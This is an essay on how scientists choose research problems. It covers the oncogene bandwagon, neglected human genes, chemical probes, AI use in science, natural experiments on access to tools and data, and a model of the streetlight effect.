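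The institute had its own reasons to welcome the theory. Its director, Vincent DeVita, used oncogenes to justify nearly $1 billion of past spending on virus research. He also told Fujimura that members of Congress fell asleep when he explained molecular genetics, but paid attention when he pointed at one of them and said that he and that member both had genes believed to cause cancer.

Students had to think about jobs. One had been studying immune cells when his professor told him, "There's the funding, go for it", so he changed his thesis topic to an oncogene called c-myc. He reasoned that he could always change again later. Established scientists could enter the field with little effort through a student. A senior investigator who studied how radiation turns cells cancerous sent his student to a nearby laboratory to learn recombinant DNA techniques. He then used those techniques to study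 whether radiation acted on oncogenes, which gave him a new line of research without giving up his old subject.

Some of the people Fujimura interviewed distinguished doability from money and fashion, though the three are hard to separate in these cases. One said, "The reason that oncogene research is surging is that the work is doable," and mentioned a productive method and quick results. He blamed funders for the emphasis on quick results. Another senior investigator complained that young scientists had to produce preliminary data on very little money before they could win a grant. He said they therefore avoided the difficult fundamental problems and added a little to a "well-plowed field".

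### How large was the bandwagon?

Between 1983 and 1987, the number of oncogene projects listed by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which includes the National Cancer Institute, grew twelvefold, from 54 to 648. Their funding grew almost nineteenfold, from $5.5 million to $103.2 million.

But 1983 was also the year the NIH created the category. Some scientists who were already studying such genes may have started to use the word "oncogene" only when it helped them get a grant, and administrators may have needed time to apply the new label consistently. The figures can't show how many of the 594 additional projects were old work under a new name.

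A second series that Fujimura reports is less open to this objection because its growth began well before anyone could file a project under oncogenes. NIH support for genetic manipulation in cancer research rose from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987. Prices in the United States nearly doubled over that decade, so the real increase was about sixfold. These figures show that the methods spread, but they don't measure how many of their users accepted the theory.

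Categories like these can be defined broadly or narrowly in any case. DeVita told Fujimura that his institute alone spent $198 million on molecular genetics in 1984, more than the NIH figure for genetic manipulation in cancer three years later. His total included people who were "tripping on oncogenes but looking for something else". The National Cancer Institute had a budget of $1.3 billion in 1987, so oncogene projects would have taken about 8% of it even if the institute had paid for all of them.

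The bandwagon would still be real if some scientists had only relabelled their work, because a scientist who calls an old project oncogene research has adapted it to an audience, which is one of the three levels. But relabelling would mean that fewer scientists had changed the question they worked on, as the student who gave up immune cells for c-myc did, and that change is what matters for problem choice.

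### Was the theory right or only convenient?

The timing suggests that convenience mattered. In early 1984 the journal *Science* described the evidence that oncogenes cause human cancer as accumulating rapidly but still circumstantial. By that year, according to Fujimura, the bandwagon was already self-sustaining. Many scientists had therefore committed themselves before they could know whether the theory was correct. But they may have joined because the theory looked promising, possibly for good reasons.

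Being right also makes a theory more convenient. If the genes had had nothing to do with cancer, even laboratories with the best probes and manuals would have run out of interesting results to publish. The virus programme had money, established methods and many trained people, but it lost support after failing to explain human tumours. Convenience can attract scientists to an idea for several years, but it is unlikely to keep them there for decades if the idea doesn't work.

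Later research supported the central claim. In 1998 American regulators approved trastuzumab, an antibody that targets the protein made by an oncogene that is overactive in some breast cancers. In 2001 they approved imatinib, which blocks the protein made by another oncogene and greatly improved the outlook for people with one form of leukaemia. Cambrosio notes in *Opening the regulatory black box of clinical cancer research* that molecular techniques and computing have significantly affected how doctors diagnose and treat patients, though commentators disagree about whether to call the change disruptive.

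The theory was incomplete, however, because many cancers also depend on the loss of genes that normally restrain growth. The best known of these, p53, was classified as an oncogene for about ten years because laboratories had unknowingly been experimenting with mutated copies. In 1989 researchers showed that the normal version suppresses tumours. The mistake was easier to make because researchers were looking for oncogenes.

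Some researchers kept hoping for a single explanation of cancer after the evidence no longer supported one. Supporters offered a unified account in 1983. Twenty years later, Harvard Magazine's *What Causes Cancer* (2003) quoted Bishop as writing that researchers were "on the track of" one.

Fujimura would probably have objected to asking whether the theory was right without also asking what it was a theory of. *Crafting Science* (1996), her book-length account of the same history, describes how cancer changed within a decade from a varied set of diseases into a disease of the genes. Earlier researchers had treated it as a disorder of the cell, the immune system or the whole body, or of the body's relations with its surroundings. If a field redefines its problem to suit a new method, success with the method doesn't prove that the redefinition was good. Kaplan had the same worry about researchers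 with a favourite technique.

The redefinition drew support away from other approaches. In 1983 DeVita said that spending on chemotherapy had fallen by about 30% in six years, though he gave scientific reasons for the cut. The Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York moved its emphasis from immunology to molecular biology. Drugs that help the immune system attack tumours became a major form of cancer treatment after 2011, so the move looks unfortunate in hindsight. But those drugs are antibodies, and their developers relied on cloned genes, so keeping the old emphasis might not have got the immunologists much further if nobody had developed the new methods.

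The National Cancer Institute (NCI) later invited scientists to propose neglected questions about cancer. NCI's *Questions from Workshops* includes old observations that nobody had explored properly and problems once thought intractable that new methods might now solve. Some important questions had evidently received too little attention, but the institute attributed this only to unspecified "various reasons", so its list doesn't show that oncogene research had drawn attention away from them.

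The effect on individuals is just as hard to judge. In the 1980s an animal research organisation in Edinburgh invested heavily in genetic engineering while its funding was shrinking. *Cuts and the cutting edge* describes how Ian Wilmut had to give up a project on why lambs die before birth and join the team that was adding genes to sheep. He may have had to drop a useful question because genetic engineering was in fashion, but his new work led to Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and nobody knows what he would have learned about the lambs.

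### A package that was hard to leave

Soil biologists have had a similar experience more recently, and some regret it. In *From 'making lists' to conducting 'well-rounded' studies*, Falkenberg, Sigl and Fochler (2023) interviewed 14 members of one soil microbe research group and 18 other soil microbial ecologists from around the world, many of them prominent.

Until about the 1990s, scientists who studied soil microbes had to grow them in the laboratory, and most won't grow there. Then scientists became able to extract DNA straight from the soil. One scientist said the field took to the new tools "like ducks to water". A doctoral student could collect samples, pay for sequencing and spend the rest of the degree analysing the data at a computer. Funding agencies encouraged this work, and departments created jobs for people who could do it.

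Before long it was hard to do anything else. One researcher recalled that a journal or funder could reject work just because it did not use the latest sequencing methods. Older techniques came to seem outdated, and scientists paid less attention to measuring what the microbes did. Many interviewees complained that the field was producing lists of which microbes lived where. They wanted to combine DNA data with experiments on living microbes and soil measurements to find out how microbes affect processes such as the carbon cycle.

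Nearly all of them favoured this change, but it came slowly. Such studies need people from several disciplines, take longer and have no standard recipe, so they are harder to fund and riskier for a career. Some senior scientists with permanent jobs had kept to the broader questions throughout. Their younger colleagues worried about not finding work without the DNA methods.

This is better evidence of harm than anything in the oncogene case, because the scientists themselves named the questions they thought more important and explained what kept them from pursuing those questions. But it is mostly their recollection and opinion, and Falkenberg and colleagues point out that people interpret the past in light of what they now believe. The lists may also have been a necessary stage. One researcher who wanted the new kind of study said the breakthrough would come from using the DNA tools within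 experiments, which nobody could have done before the tools existed.

### The right tool for which job?

In 1992 Fujimura and the sociologist Adele Clarke edited *The Right Tools for the Job*, a collection of studies of the materials that twentieth-century biologists used, from rats and test tubes to stuffed animals. They argued that tools and jobs shape each other, though the title may suggest that the job comes first. Scientists adjust a question to the materials they can get, and they also alter the materials to suit the question.

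The best-known example is the fruit fly *Drosophila*, a standard organism, meaning a species that scientists have bred and documented for laboratory use. The historian Robert Kohler told its story in *Lords of the Fly* (1994). The fly was cheap, bred quickly and suited student projects, and Thomas Hunt Morgan, a biologist at Columbia University in New York, first used it to look for evolutionary change, not to map genes. In 1910 his group found a male with white eyes instead of red, and other mutants followed. The more flies the group bred to study these mutants, the more new mutants it found. Kohler compared the fly to a breeder reactor, a nuclear reactor that produces more fuel than it uses.

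Morgan and his students soon had too many mutants for their old methods of classification. They began to map where each gene lay on the chromosomes, using the fact that genes close together tend to be inherited together. Mapping made good use of a large supply of mutants, so the animal they studied helped lead them to the question.

Mapping then led the Columbia group to change the fly itself. Wild flies carried hidden genetic differences that made distances on the map inconsistent, so the group bred these differences out over many generations. The resulting flies were much better for mapping and less like flies in nature. The group also gave its stocks away freely to other laboratories, which could then start mapping almost at once, much as a later biologist could with an oncogene probe.

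The standard fly was less useful for other purposes. Theodosius Dobzhansky, who wanted to know how genes vary in natural populations, turned to a wild relative of the laboratory species in the 1930s. George Beadle wanted to know what genes do chemically. He and the embryologist Boris Ephrussi studied how genes control eye colour by transplanting developing eyes from one fly larva to another. The work was delicate and slow. Beadle eventually switched to another organism to pursue the same question. He and the biochemist Edward Tatum chose a bread mould that could live on a few simple nutrients, damaged its genes with X-rays and looked for strains that could no longer make a particular vitamin. They published their first results in 1941.

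## What publication records and surveys show

The fruit fly and the oncogene are well-documented cases, but a writer can choose cases that suit an argument. Human genes allow a more systematic check because there is a complete list of what researchers could have studied, which few other fields have. The human genome contains about 19,000 protein-coding genes, and public databases link each one to the papers about it. Researchers can therefore count the papers on every gene, including genes that hardly anyone has studied, and compare the counts with how easy the genes were to work on.

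If the genes that are easiest to work on have the most papers, convenience is one possible explanation, but a study has to rule out at least some others to show that ease matters. Those genes might be more important, because cells may make a lot of a protein when they need a lot of it, and abundant proteins are easier to find. Biologists might also return to familiar genes out of habit, or because journals, funders and hiring committees reward them for it.

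### Predicting which genes biologists study

Most research on human genes concentrates on about 2,000 of them. To find out why, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (*Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, 2018) collected 430 features of each gene, such as its length, the electric charge of its protein and how much of that protein cells contain. None of the features included who had studied the gene. They trained a machine-learning model on 90% of the 12,948 genes with complete data and had it predict the number of papers on each gene in the other 10%. They repeated this at least 400 times with different random splits.

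The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 means the model put the genes in exactly the right order and 0 means it did no better than chance. The predictions account for about 40% of the variation in the ranks. Using only fifteen of the features still gave a correlation of 0.61. Biologists had already suspected that all fifteen affected how well older methods worked on a gene. Six of them measure the amount of the gene's protein or RNA (the working copy of a gene) in cells, or the number of tissues that contain it. In the 1980s, biologists were much more likely to succeed in isolating a protein if cells contained a lot of it.

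Stoeger and colleagues concluded that biologists still mainly study genes whose properties made experiments easier in the 1980s and 1990s, rather than the genes that matter most to health. The overall pattern across thousands of choices is fairly predictable, even if each choice is as unpredictable as Knorr-Cetina thought.

An early start seems to have lasting effects. The genes described by 1991 made up 16% of the total but accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. The 430 features predicted the year of a gene's first report with a correlation of 0.48, less well than they predicted its number of papers. The correlation rose to 0.71 when the researchers added the years in which biologists had first described related genes in standard organisms such as mice and flies. Even within families of closely related genes, the first member (such as AKT1) usually has more papers than the second (AKT2),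 and differences in importance are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The researchers came closest to a perfect prediction, at 0.87, when they added the number of papers on related genes in other species. This figure is much weaker evidence about the role of ease than the others, because the researchers were predicting attention to a gene partly from attention to its relatives. A gene that is important in mice is likely to be important in people too, and biologists would then study both versions even if they were difficult to study.

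Predictions of NIH funding were about as accurate as those for papers, with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 features about each gene's known links to disease raised the correlation only to 0.73, and using those features alone gave 0.43. If funding mainly followed medical importance, the disease links should have added far more. But the funding result isn't independent of the result for papers. Stoeger and colleagues estimated a gene's funding by dividing each grant among the papers it supported, and then among the genes in those papers, so any gene with many papers would appear well funded.

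A gene's importance does affect how much scientists study it. The most studied genes were three to five times more likely than the least studied to be genes that people can't easily do without, or that genome-wide comparisons had linked to a human trait. The gap in attention, by the researchers' measure, was 13-fold. A few genes also attracted far more papers after scientists recognised their medical importance. Genes that are undetectable in most adult tissues usually have few papers, but biologists study one of them, TERT, heavily because its absence stops cells from multiplying too much.

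Four of the fifteen best predictors describe how sensitive a gene is to mutations, and Stoeger and colleagues use that sensitivity elsewhere in the paper as a sign of a gene's importance. Some of the model's accuracy may therefore come from how important genes are rather than how easy they are to study. The results rule out the idea that attention simply follows known medical importance, but they don't show exactly how much of it convenience explains.

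Many neglected human genes are probably no longer hard to study, at least in the lab. If a paper about ten genes counts as a tenth of a paper for each, 27% of human genes have a total of less than one paper. For 83% of these genes, databases already contain results that a biologist could use to plan an experiment. A gene that was hard to study in 1985 can therefore remain obscure long after the obstacle has gone, and the reason must then be scientists' habits or the rewards they face.

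Career concerns may be one reason scientists avoid little-studied genes. Stoeger and colleagues found that junior scientists who had published on the least studied fifth of genes were less likely to go on to lead their own research than those who had published on the middle fifth. The difference between the middle fifth and the most studied fifth was much smaller, so a cautious student would only need to avoid the most obscure genes. But the comparison doesn't show that working on obscure genes damages careers, because students in less well-connected laboratories may be more likely to end up with those genes, and their prospects may have been worse from the start.

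Changing the rules for grants may not be enough to shift research toward unfamiliar genes. The NIH has grants for exploratory research that don't require preliminary data, which should make it easier to propose work on such genes. Among the papers these grants supported, 5% of genes still accounted for about half of the research, much as in the rest of the literature.

### Where little-known genes drop out

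Biologists can now often test nearly every gene in one experiment, for example by comparing the activity of all genes in healthy and diseased tissue, or by searching the DNA of thousands of people for variants that are more common in those with a disease. Little-known genes take no extra work at this stage, so if older methods were the only obstacle to studying them, attention should have spread more evenly across genes once these experiments became common.

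*Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson et al., 2024) reports that 44% of the genes an NIH programme identified as promising targets for Alzheimer's disease had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on the disease. Richardson and colleagues examined 909 genome-wide studies of four types to find out where such genes drop out of research. They considered whether the experiments rarely detected the genes, whether the scientists who ran the experiments passed over them, or whether later scientists failed to follow them up.

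In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes showed a significant change in at least one experiment, but the titles and abstracts named only 161 of them. No abstract could list thousands of genes, but the 161 were much better known than the full set, which was about as well studied as human genes in general. The pattern held when Richardson and colleagues applied stricter or looser thresholds for a significant result, so weak results are unlikely to explain it. The 1,678 papers that cited these studies mostly showed the same preference for well-known genes.

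Biologists therefore drop most little-known genes between detecting them in an experiment and publishing the results. This can't be because the genes were too hard to detect, but they may have been too hard to follow up. To find out what a protein does, a laboratory may need an antibody that recognises it or a purified sample, and for an obscure gene it may have to make its own. A title and abstract can't show whether the scientists lacked such tools, tried them and failed, or never considered the gene.

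Richardson and colleagues found no citation penalty for studying obscure genes, though expecting one may lead scientists to avoid them. Since 2001, papers on less-studied genes have tended to receive more citations, and in genome-wide studies a gene's popularity made no significant difference. But published papers overrepresent successful projects. A journal may accept a paper on an obscure gene only if the result is striking, and a student whose work on one produced nothing publishable would not be counted. A young scientist could reasonably fear having nothing to publish more than publishing a poorly cited paper.

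The group also collected 45 factors that other researchers had proposed as reasons for neglecting a gene. Of these, 33 correlated with the choice of genes in at least one type of study. The best yes-or-no predictor was whether a widely used catalogue offered a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that biologists use to put a gene into cells) for the gene. The best numerical predictor was the number of existing papers on the gene.

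The plasmid result could mean that scientists choose genes for which they can order materials, but Richardson and colleagues suspect that a catalogue has many plasmids for popular genes because the groups that study those genes make and deposit them. If so, research on a gene makes more plasmids available, which may then attract more research. Many of the 45 factors also correlate with one another, so these data can't separate the effect of ease from that of habit.

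One example suggests how neglecting certain genes can hold back discoveries. Richardson and colleagues built a tool that helps biologists find little-studied genes in their results, and used an early version to look for genes connected with ageing. They noticed that a gene called Sfpq is less active in old mice. Other scientists had shown that cells need Sfpq to copy long genes into RNA, so they guessed that long genes in general become less active with age. Data from several species supported this, and they published the result in December 2022. But two other groups published the same finding within the next three months, so the neglect of Sfpq can't have held the idea back for long.

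### Do biologists follow the supply of chemical probes?

A better test would compare proteins that looked equally promising at the start but did not all get the same tools. A group that included the biochemist Aled Edwards found something close to this in a family of 48 human proteins called nuclear receptors, which switch genes on and off in response to hormones and similar substances. The group published a short account in *Nature* in 2011 and a longer one the same year in *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade* (Isserlin, Bader and colleagues, 2011).

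Scientists discovered about 30 of these receptors in the mid-1990s. They didn't know what the receptors did, but thought all of them might be drug targets. Companies tried to make a chemical probe for each one. A chemical probe is a small molecule that activates or blocks a particular protein, unlike the DNA probes used in oncogene research. It lets a biologist see what changes in a cell or an animal. The companies succeeded with only some of the receptors.

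By 2009, biologists could buy a high-quality probe for all 19 of the receptors with the most papers, but for only two of the other 29. Eight of the new receptors had become major subjects of research, and Isserlin and colleagues knew of only one thing the eight had in common, which was a good commercial probe. Before probes were available, new receptors attracted interest fastest if they had links to disease or if removing the gene from an animal had striking effects. In the longer run, the supply of probes predicted attention better than either.

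This is stronger evidence than the plasmids provide. Habit can't explain why receptors that scientists discovered together came to receive different amounts of research, since nobody had a tradition of studying any of them. Research on a receptor also tended to increase after its probe came out. Among the 12 most cited papers on nuclear receptors, two reported a new probe and the other ten used one.

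Isserlin and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate causation from correlation. The receptors may have looked equally promising in 1995, but the ones that companies could affect with a molecule may have turned out to matter more in medicine. The six receptors with the most papers all had marketed drugs, which bring money and an audience as well as a tool. Poor or unobtainable probes did little to raise interest, as one would expect if biologists need workable tools, but suppliers also prefer to stock molecules that many customers already want. Separating these possibilities would require making a tool available to some scientists for reasons unrelated to their research, as later happened with genetically engineered mice.

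Two other protein families show how far the result might extend. Among protein kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on and off, the 50 most popular in 2002 were the subject of 84% of the papers up to that year. In 2009, several years after scientists had published a complete list of the family, the same 50 were still the subject of 74% of the papers, and the 300 least popular were the subject of 5%. The clearest exceptions to this pattern were three kinases that geneticists had linked to cancer or Parkinson's disease.

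Ion channels, which let charged particles through cell membranes, had very few probes specific enough to distinguish one channel from another. Research on them was also uneven, with a tenth of the channels receiving half of it, but it mostly followed links to disease. Biologists thus seem to choose more by importance when no channel is much easier to study than the rest. The unevenness also means that a lack of probes can't be the only reason research concentrates on a few proteins.

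### Scientists who use AI

Many sciences have adopted machine learning, which works far better where data is plentiful. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and checked its classifications against those of human experts. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

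Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project 1.37 years sooner. AI may not have caused all of these differences, because a scientist who publishes thirty papers has more chances to use AI in at least one than a scientist who publishes three. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which reduces this concern, but they said they could not fully establish cause.

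To measure the range of topics, they used another language model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew random batches of papers and measured the diameter of the region each batch covered. The median diameter for AI papers was 4.63% smaller than for other papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

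The paper's abstract states that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics by this amount, a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The comparison is between AI papers and other papers, not between science before and after AI, and fewer than 1% of papers used AI. Papers that share any method might also score as somewhat similar in a language model because they share vocabulary. Individual AI papers did not lead to narrower work, either. An AI paper and the papers citing it covered a 3.46% wider range of topics than a non-AI paper and the papers citing it, although papers citing the same AI work cited each other 22% less often.

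Hao and colleagues found that scientists' use of AI on a topic was almost unrelated to the topic's popularity, the impact of earlier work on it or its priority for funders. The amount of available data mattered much more. This weakens the explanation that scientists choose problems for the rewards, at least as far as it depends on funders' priorities. The role of data is harder to separate from past effort, because scientists have usually collected the most data on things they already cared about.

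Hao and colleagues compare concentrating on data-rich topics to searching under a lamp post, and worry about questions for which little data can exist, such as those about origins. One of them, James Evans, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) that problems start when everyone relies on AI to analyse existing data and suggest research directions. This may be a sensible choice for each scientist, who needs papers and money to stay in research, but it harms science as a whole.

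Most of the papers in this study also predate chatbots such as ChatGPT, which help with many more tasks than data analysis. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of 637 American and British scientists with 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection.

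AI has made it easier to think of hypotheses, but not much easier to grow cells or keep mice. A laboratory with time to test five ideas has to reject far more if it has fifty plausible ones than if it has eight, so its standard for choosing will have more influence on what it studies. In an interview with Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Mihai Codreanu described the choice between a hypothesis that is easy to test but adds little and one that is expensive and uncertain but potentially much more valuable. He thought AI might help to score the candidates. He also said that his team had not measured the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog of untested ideas, so some of the backlog's growth may consist of ideas not worth testing.

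Nearly half of the scientists surveyed said that AI encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work. Yet most also said that it was broadening research agendas and raising ambition in their fields. Both could be true if AI shows people a wider range of problems but helps them most with the routine ones. Hall (2026) points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that recruitment through online panels may have brought too many frequent AI users into the sample.

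AI companies also have records of how scientists use their products. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions with the company's model Claude. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that scientists used Claude most for work it already did well, not for the problems they called hardest. This resembles Kaplan's boy with the hammer, but it shows which tasks scientists give the tool, not which research problems they choose. A biologist who has Claude write her code so that she can spend longer on a difficult animal experiment may be working on a harder problem than before.

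AI can also influence problem choice directly. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists exploring research directions often asked it what to investigate. Once they had a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. If many scientists ask the same model for ideas, they may receive similar suggestions, which could narrow research even if the suggested problems are no easier than the alternatives.

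### Asking scientists how they choose

For a book published in 1983, the sociologists Busch and Lacy surveyed more than 1,400 American agricultural scientists and interviewed others in depth to learn how individuals, organisations and disciplines influence what scientists study. Agricultural research is a useful case because farmers bring problems to it from outside. Advisers pass on farmers' requests and translate them into the technical language of a particular research group. A farmer's problem may therefore have changed to suit the group's methods before any scientist decides whether to work on it.

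Surveys of problem choice often ask scientists to rate criteria such as curiosity, benefit to society, funding and facilities. The ratings are hard to interpret because scientists may rule out infeasible problems before they start comparing the rest. For example, a scientist's field might have 100 open questions, of which her laboratory could answer ten. If she picks the most important of the ten, she can honestly rate importance first and facilities last, although facilities eliminated 90 questions and importance only nine. If she never thought about the 90, she won't know that she left them out.

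Scientists' stated values can also stay the same while their research changes. Four surveys between 1989 and 2015 found that agricultural and life scientists at major American land-grant universities consistently preferred curiosity and public benefit to commercial goals. The scientists also reported more pressure to publish in leading journals and win competitive grants, and less time for science. Over the same period, biologists acquired the human genome sequence and many new ways of reading and altering DNA.

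Scientists may be more candid about research in general than about their own choices. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* cites a 2015 Pew survey of scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science, in which about 69% said that the pursuit of quick results had too much influence on the direction of research. This is good evidence that the complaint is widespread, but the question was about research as a whole. Scientists can object to quick projects without knowing how many of their colleagues would choose slower ones if they had the money.

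The scientists who told Codreanu and colleagues that AI encouraged safer projects were describing their own work, but they could only guess what they would have worked on without AI. Checking their guesses would require following similar scientists who didn't have the tool.

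## Experiments on access to tools and data

Publication counts did not show whether chemical probes drew biologists to certain nuclear receptors or were sold for the more important ones. A sudden change in access to a tool can settle such a question if the change is unrelated to the research itself. For example, a tool can become cheap almost overnight when its patent holder makes concessions to a government agency, even though the questions scientists could study with it are no more promising than before.

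Studying such a change still requires a comparison group, because the number of papers and the popularity of topics change anyway. Suppose papers that use a newly cheap tool rise from 100 a year to 150, while papers that use a similar tool at an unchanged price rise from 100 to 120. The lower price then accounts for 30 of the 50 extra papers, assuming the two sets would otherwise have grown by the same amount. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. They can't test the assumption directly, so they look at whether the two sets grew by similar amounts before the price fell.

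### Mice, a games console and satellite images

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont held patents on two methods of genetically engineering mice, Cre-lox and Onco. Academics who wanted to use them needed an expensive licence and had to report to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999 DuPont signed agreements with the NIH that let academics get the mice by filling in a one-page form and paying a small fee. The agreements did not cover knock-out mice, which biologists make by a third method, and access to them did not change.

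Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, used the knock-out mice as their comparison group. They linked 2,171 engineered mice to the papers that first described them, then tracked later citations to those papers. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), most of the new citations to the Cre-lox and Onco papers after the agreements came from authors who had not cited them before. The subjects of the citing papers, measured by their keywords, also changed. Papers that cite a mouse usually introduce fewer new keywords as the mouse gets older. This decline continued for the knock-out mice, but the number of new keywords rose again for the Cre-lox and Onco mice. Scientists did not create fewer new mice, although weaker patent rights might have discouraged them from doing so.

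A high entry fee discourages scientists from trying untested ideas, because the laboratory has to pay before it knows whether an idea will produce results. A group that already has the mice and a productive line of research can continue that work. Expensive access can therefore narrow the range of questions scientists study, even if the total amount of research hardly changes.

The Kinect, a $150 motion sensor that Microsoft launched for its Xbox games console in November 2010, became a research tool by accident. Within a week, a Spanish student had released software that let other devices read its data. Engineers who programmed machines to track movement had been using cameras that cost $10,000 to $20,000 and writing much of their own code to interpret the images. The Kinect did much of that interpretation for them.

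*Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) compared engineers and computer scientists who worked on motion sensing with others who had similar records before 2010, the year Microsoft launched its Kinect motion sensor. After the launch, researchers who had already published on motion sensing produced 9% more papers than their matches and covered about 5% more distinct topics a year. Those who took up motion sensing after the launch produced 65% more papers than their matches and covered 43% more topics. One of these newcomers, who had worked on sound waves, began using audio and video together to detect seizures in infants.

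The figures for outsiders probably exaggerate the sensor's effect, because Furman and Teodoridis identified outsiders by their later papers on motion sensing. Someone who starts publishing on a new subject will usually cover more topics than someone who doesn't. The outsiders also published 36% more than their matches on subjects other than motion sensing. Furman and Teodoridis interpret this as a wider benefit of the technology, but it could mean that energetic researchers were more likely to try it. The smaller figures for insiders don't have this problem, because Furman and Teodoridis identified insiders by their earlier papers.

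In an earlier paper, *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, Teodoridis found that specialists from other areas tended to enter Kinect research by working with generalists, whose knowledge was broad enough to connect the two subjects.

Access to data can change as suddenly as access to equipment. Landsat, an American satellite programme, has photographed the Earth's surface since 1972. In 1985 the US government handed it to a private operator, which charged $4,400 an image and did not let scientists share the images they bought. The government took the programme back in 1995, cut the price to $2,500 and allowed free sharing. Six images for a study would have cost $26,400 before the change and $15,000 after it, when scientists could also get them free from a colleague who already had them.

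Clouds and technical faults had left some parts of the world with few usable images, so a price cut could do little for research on those places. *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) therefore compared places that had many good images by 1985 with places that had few. After 1995, the number of papers on the well-covered places tripled relative to the others, and the number of highly cited papers rose sixfold. Both numbers started low, since the average place was the subject of only 0.15 papers a year.

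Scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions benefited disproportionately. New users tended to study neglected regions near their homes and to introduce new topics, such as the spread of a disease carried by freshwater snails in Sichuan, China. Nagaraj and colleagues found similar effects on the number of papers when they left out China, where science was growing quickly in those years anyway.

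Biologists also share living materials through central collections, such as the American Type Culture Collection, which took over the oncogene probes in Fujimura's study. Scientists may deposit their most important materials there, and those would have been cited often anyway. In *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Furman and Stern (2011) tried to separate this from the effect of the collection itself. According to MIT News, they compared 108 articles whose materials had suddenly been transferred there from less accessible collections with 108 similar articles. In an early draft, Furman and Stern (2002) estimated that a deposit raised an article's citation rate by 81%. The collection also certifies what it distributes, so biologists may have used the materials more both because they trusted them and because they could get them easily. Citation counts don't show whether biologists asked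 a wider range of questions.

### Losing equipment

Fires, floods and explosions in laboratories make it possible to study the effect of losing tools rather than gaining them. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2021), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, found that scientists published substantially less for a long time after losing specialised equipment and materials built up for a particular purpose. Those who lost only generic equipment soon recovered. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation & Competition (2021) adds that scientists in older laboratories, who had presumably lost more obsolete equipment, were more likely to change the direction of their research, and that their output recovered.

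Some scientists who changed subjects after losing old machines had apparently been choosing problems that suited their equipment, since the loss would have given them no reason to leave subjects they studied only out of interest. Baruffaldi et al. (2020), in *Fire & mice*, likewise found that scientists who lost their supply of laboratory mice after a fire published more exploratory work on topics new to them. Losing a tool can therefore broaden an individual's research, although the loss is expensive.

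*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) used much larger disasters to compare how much equipment and people matter. Losing 10% of a department's scientific talent to Nazi dismissals lowered its output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect lasted. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment to Allied bombing lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect faded. This fits the quick recovery from losing generic equipment, but suggests that tools explain only part of what a laboratory can do.

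### How a good lead can stop a search

Mice, sensors and satellite images can help answer many questions, but a published finding that one gene looks promising makes one project more attractive than the rest. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to show when such a finding can leave everyone worse off, even if it is true and everyone responds rationally.

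The model has N searchers and A projects, with at least as many searchers as projects. Each project is worth L, M or H (low, medium or high), with probabilities l, m and h. Everyone knows these probabilities but not which project is worth what. The search lasts two periods, and in each period the searchers take turns choosing a project. They can see which projects others have chosen, but they learn their values only at the end of the period. In each period, each searcher earns the full value of the project they chose, even if others chose it too.

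An untried project is worth E = lL + mM + hH on average. If the searchers know nothing about any project, they lose nothing by spreading out, and they learn more that way. They try all A projects in the first period, and the chance that at least one is worth H is 1 − (1 − h)ᴬ. In the second period they all move to the best one.

Now suppose everyone learns at the start that a certain project is worth M. A searcher who tries an unknown project instead gives up M − E in the first period, on average. With probability h the unknown project turns out to be worth H, and the searcher then gains H − M in the second period. So it pays to stay with the known project if

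M − E > h(H − M).

Every searcher faces the same comparison. If the condition holds, they all take the known project twice and nobody ever finds H.

Hoelzemann and colleagues give an example with five searchers and five projects, where L, M and H are 0, 6 and 15 and their probabilities are 70%, 10% and 20%. An untried project is then worth 3.6 on average. A searcher who tries one instead of taking 6 gives up an expected 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 in the first period and gains an expected 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 in the second. All five therefore take 6 in both periods, and the group earns 60.

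Without the information, each searcher would have earned 3.6 on average in the first period. There would have been a 67% chance that one of the five projects was worth 15, and the best of them would have been worth about 11 on average. The group would have expected to earn about 73.

The searchers settle too early because most of the benefit of exploring goes to other people. A lone explorer gives up 2.4, but each of the five searchers gains an expected 1.8 from the result, for a total of 9. Each would rather somebody else explored, which economists call free-riding. The group could still benefit from the information. If one searcher took the known project and the other four each tried a different unknown one, the group would expect to earn 77, more than it could without the information.

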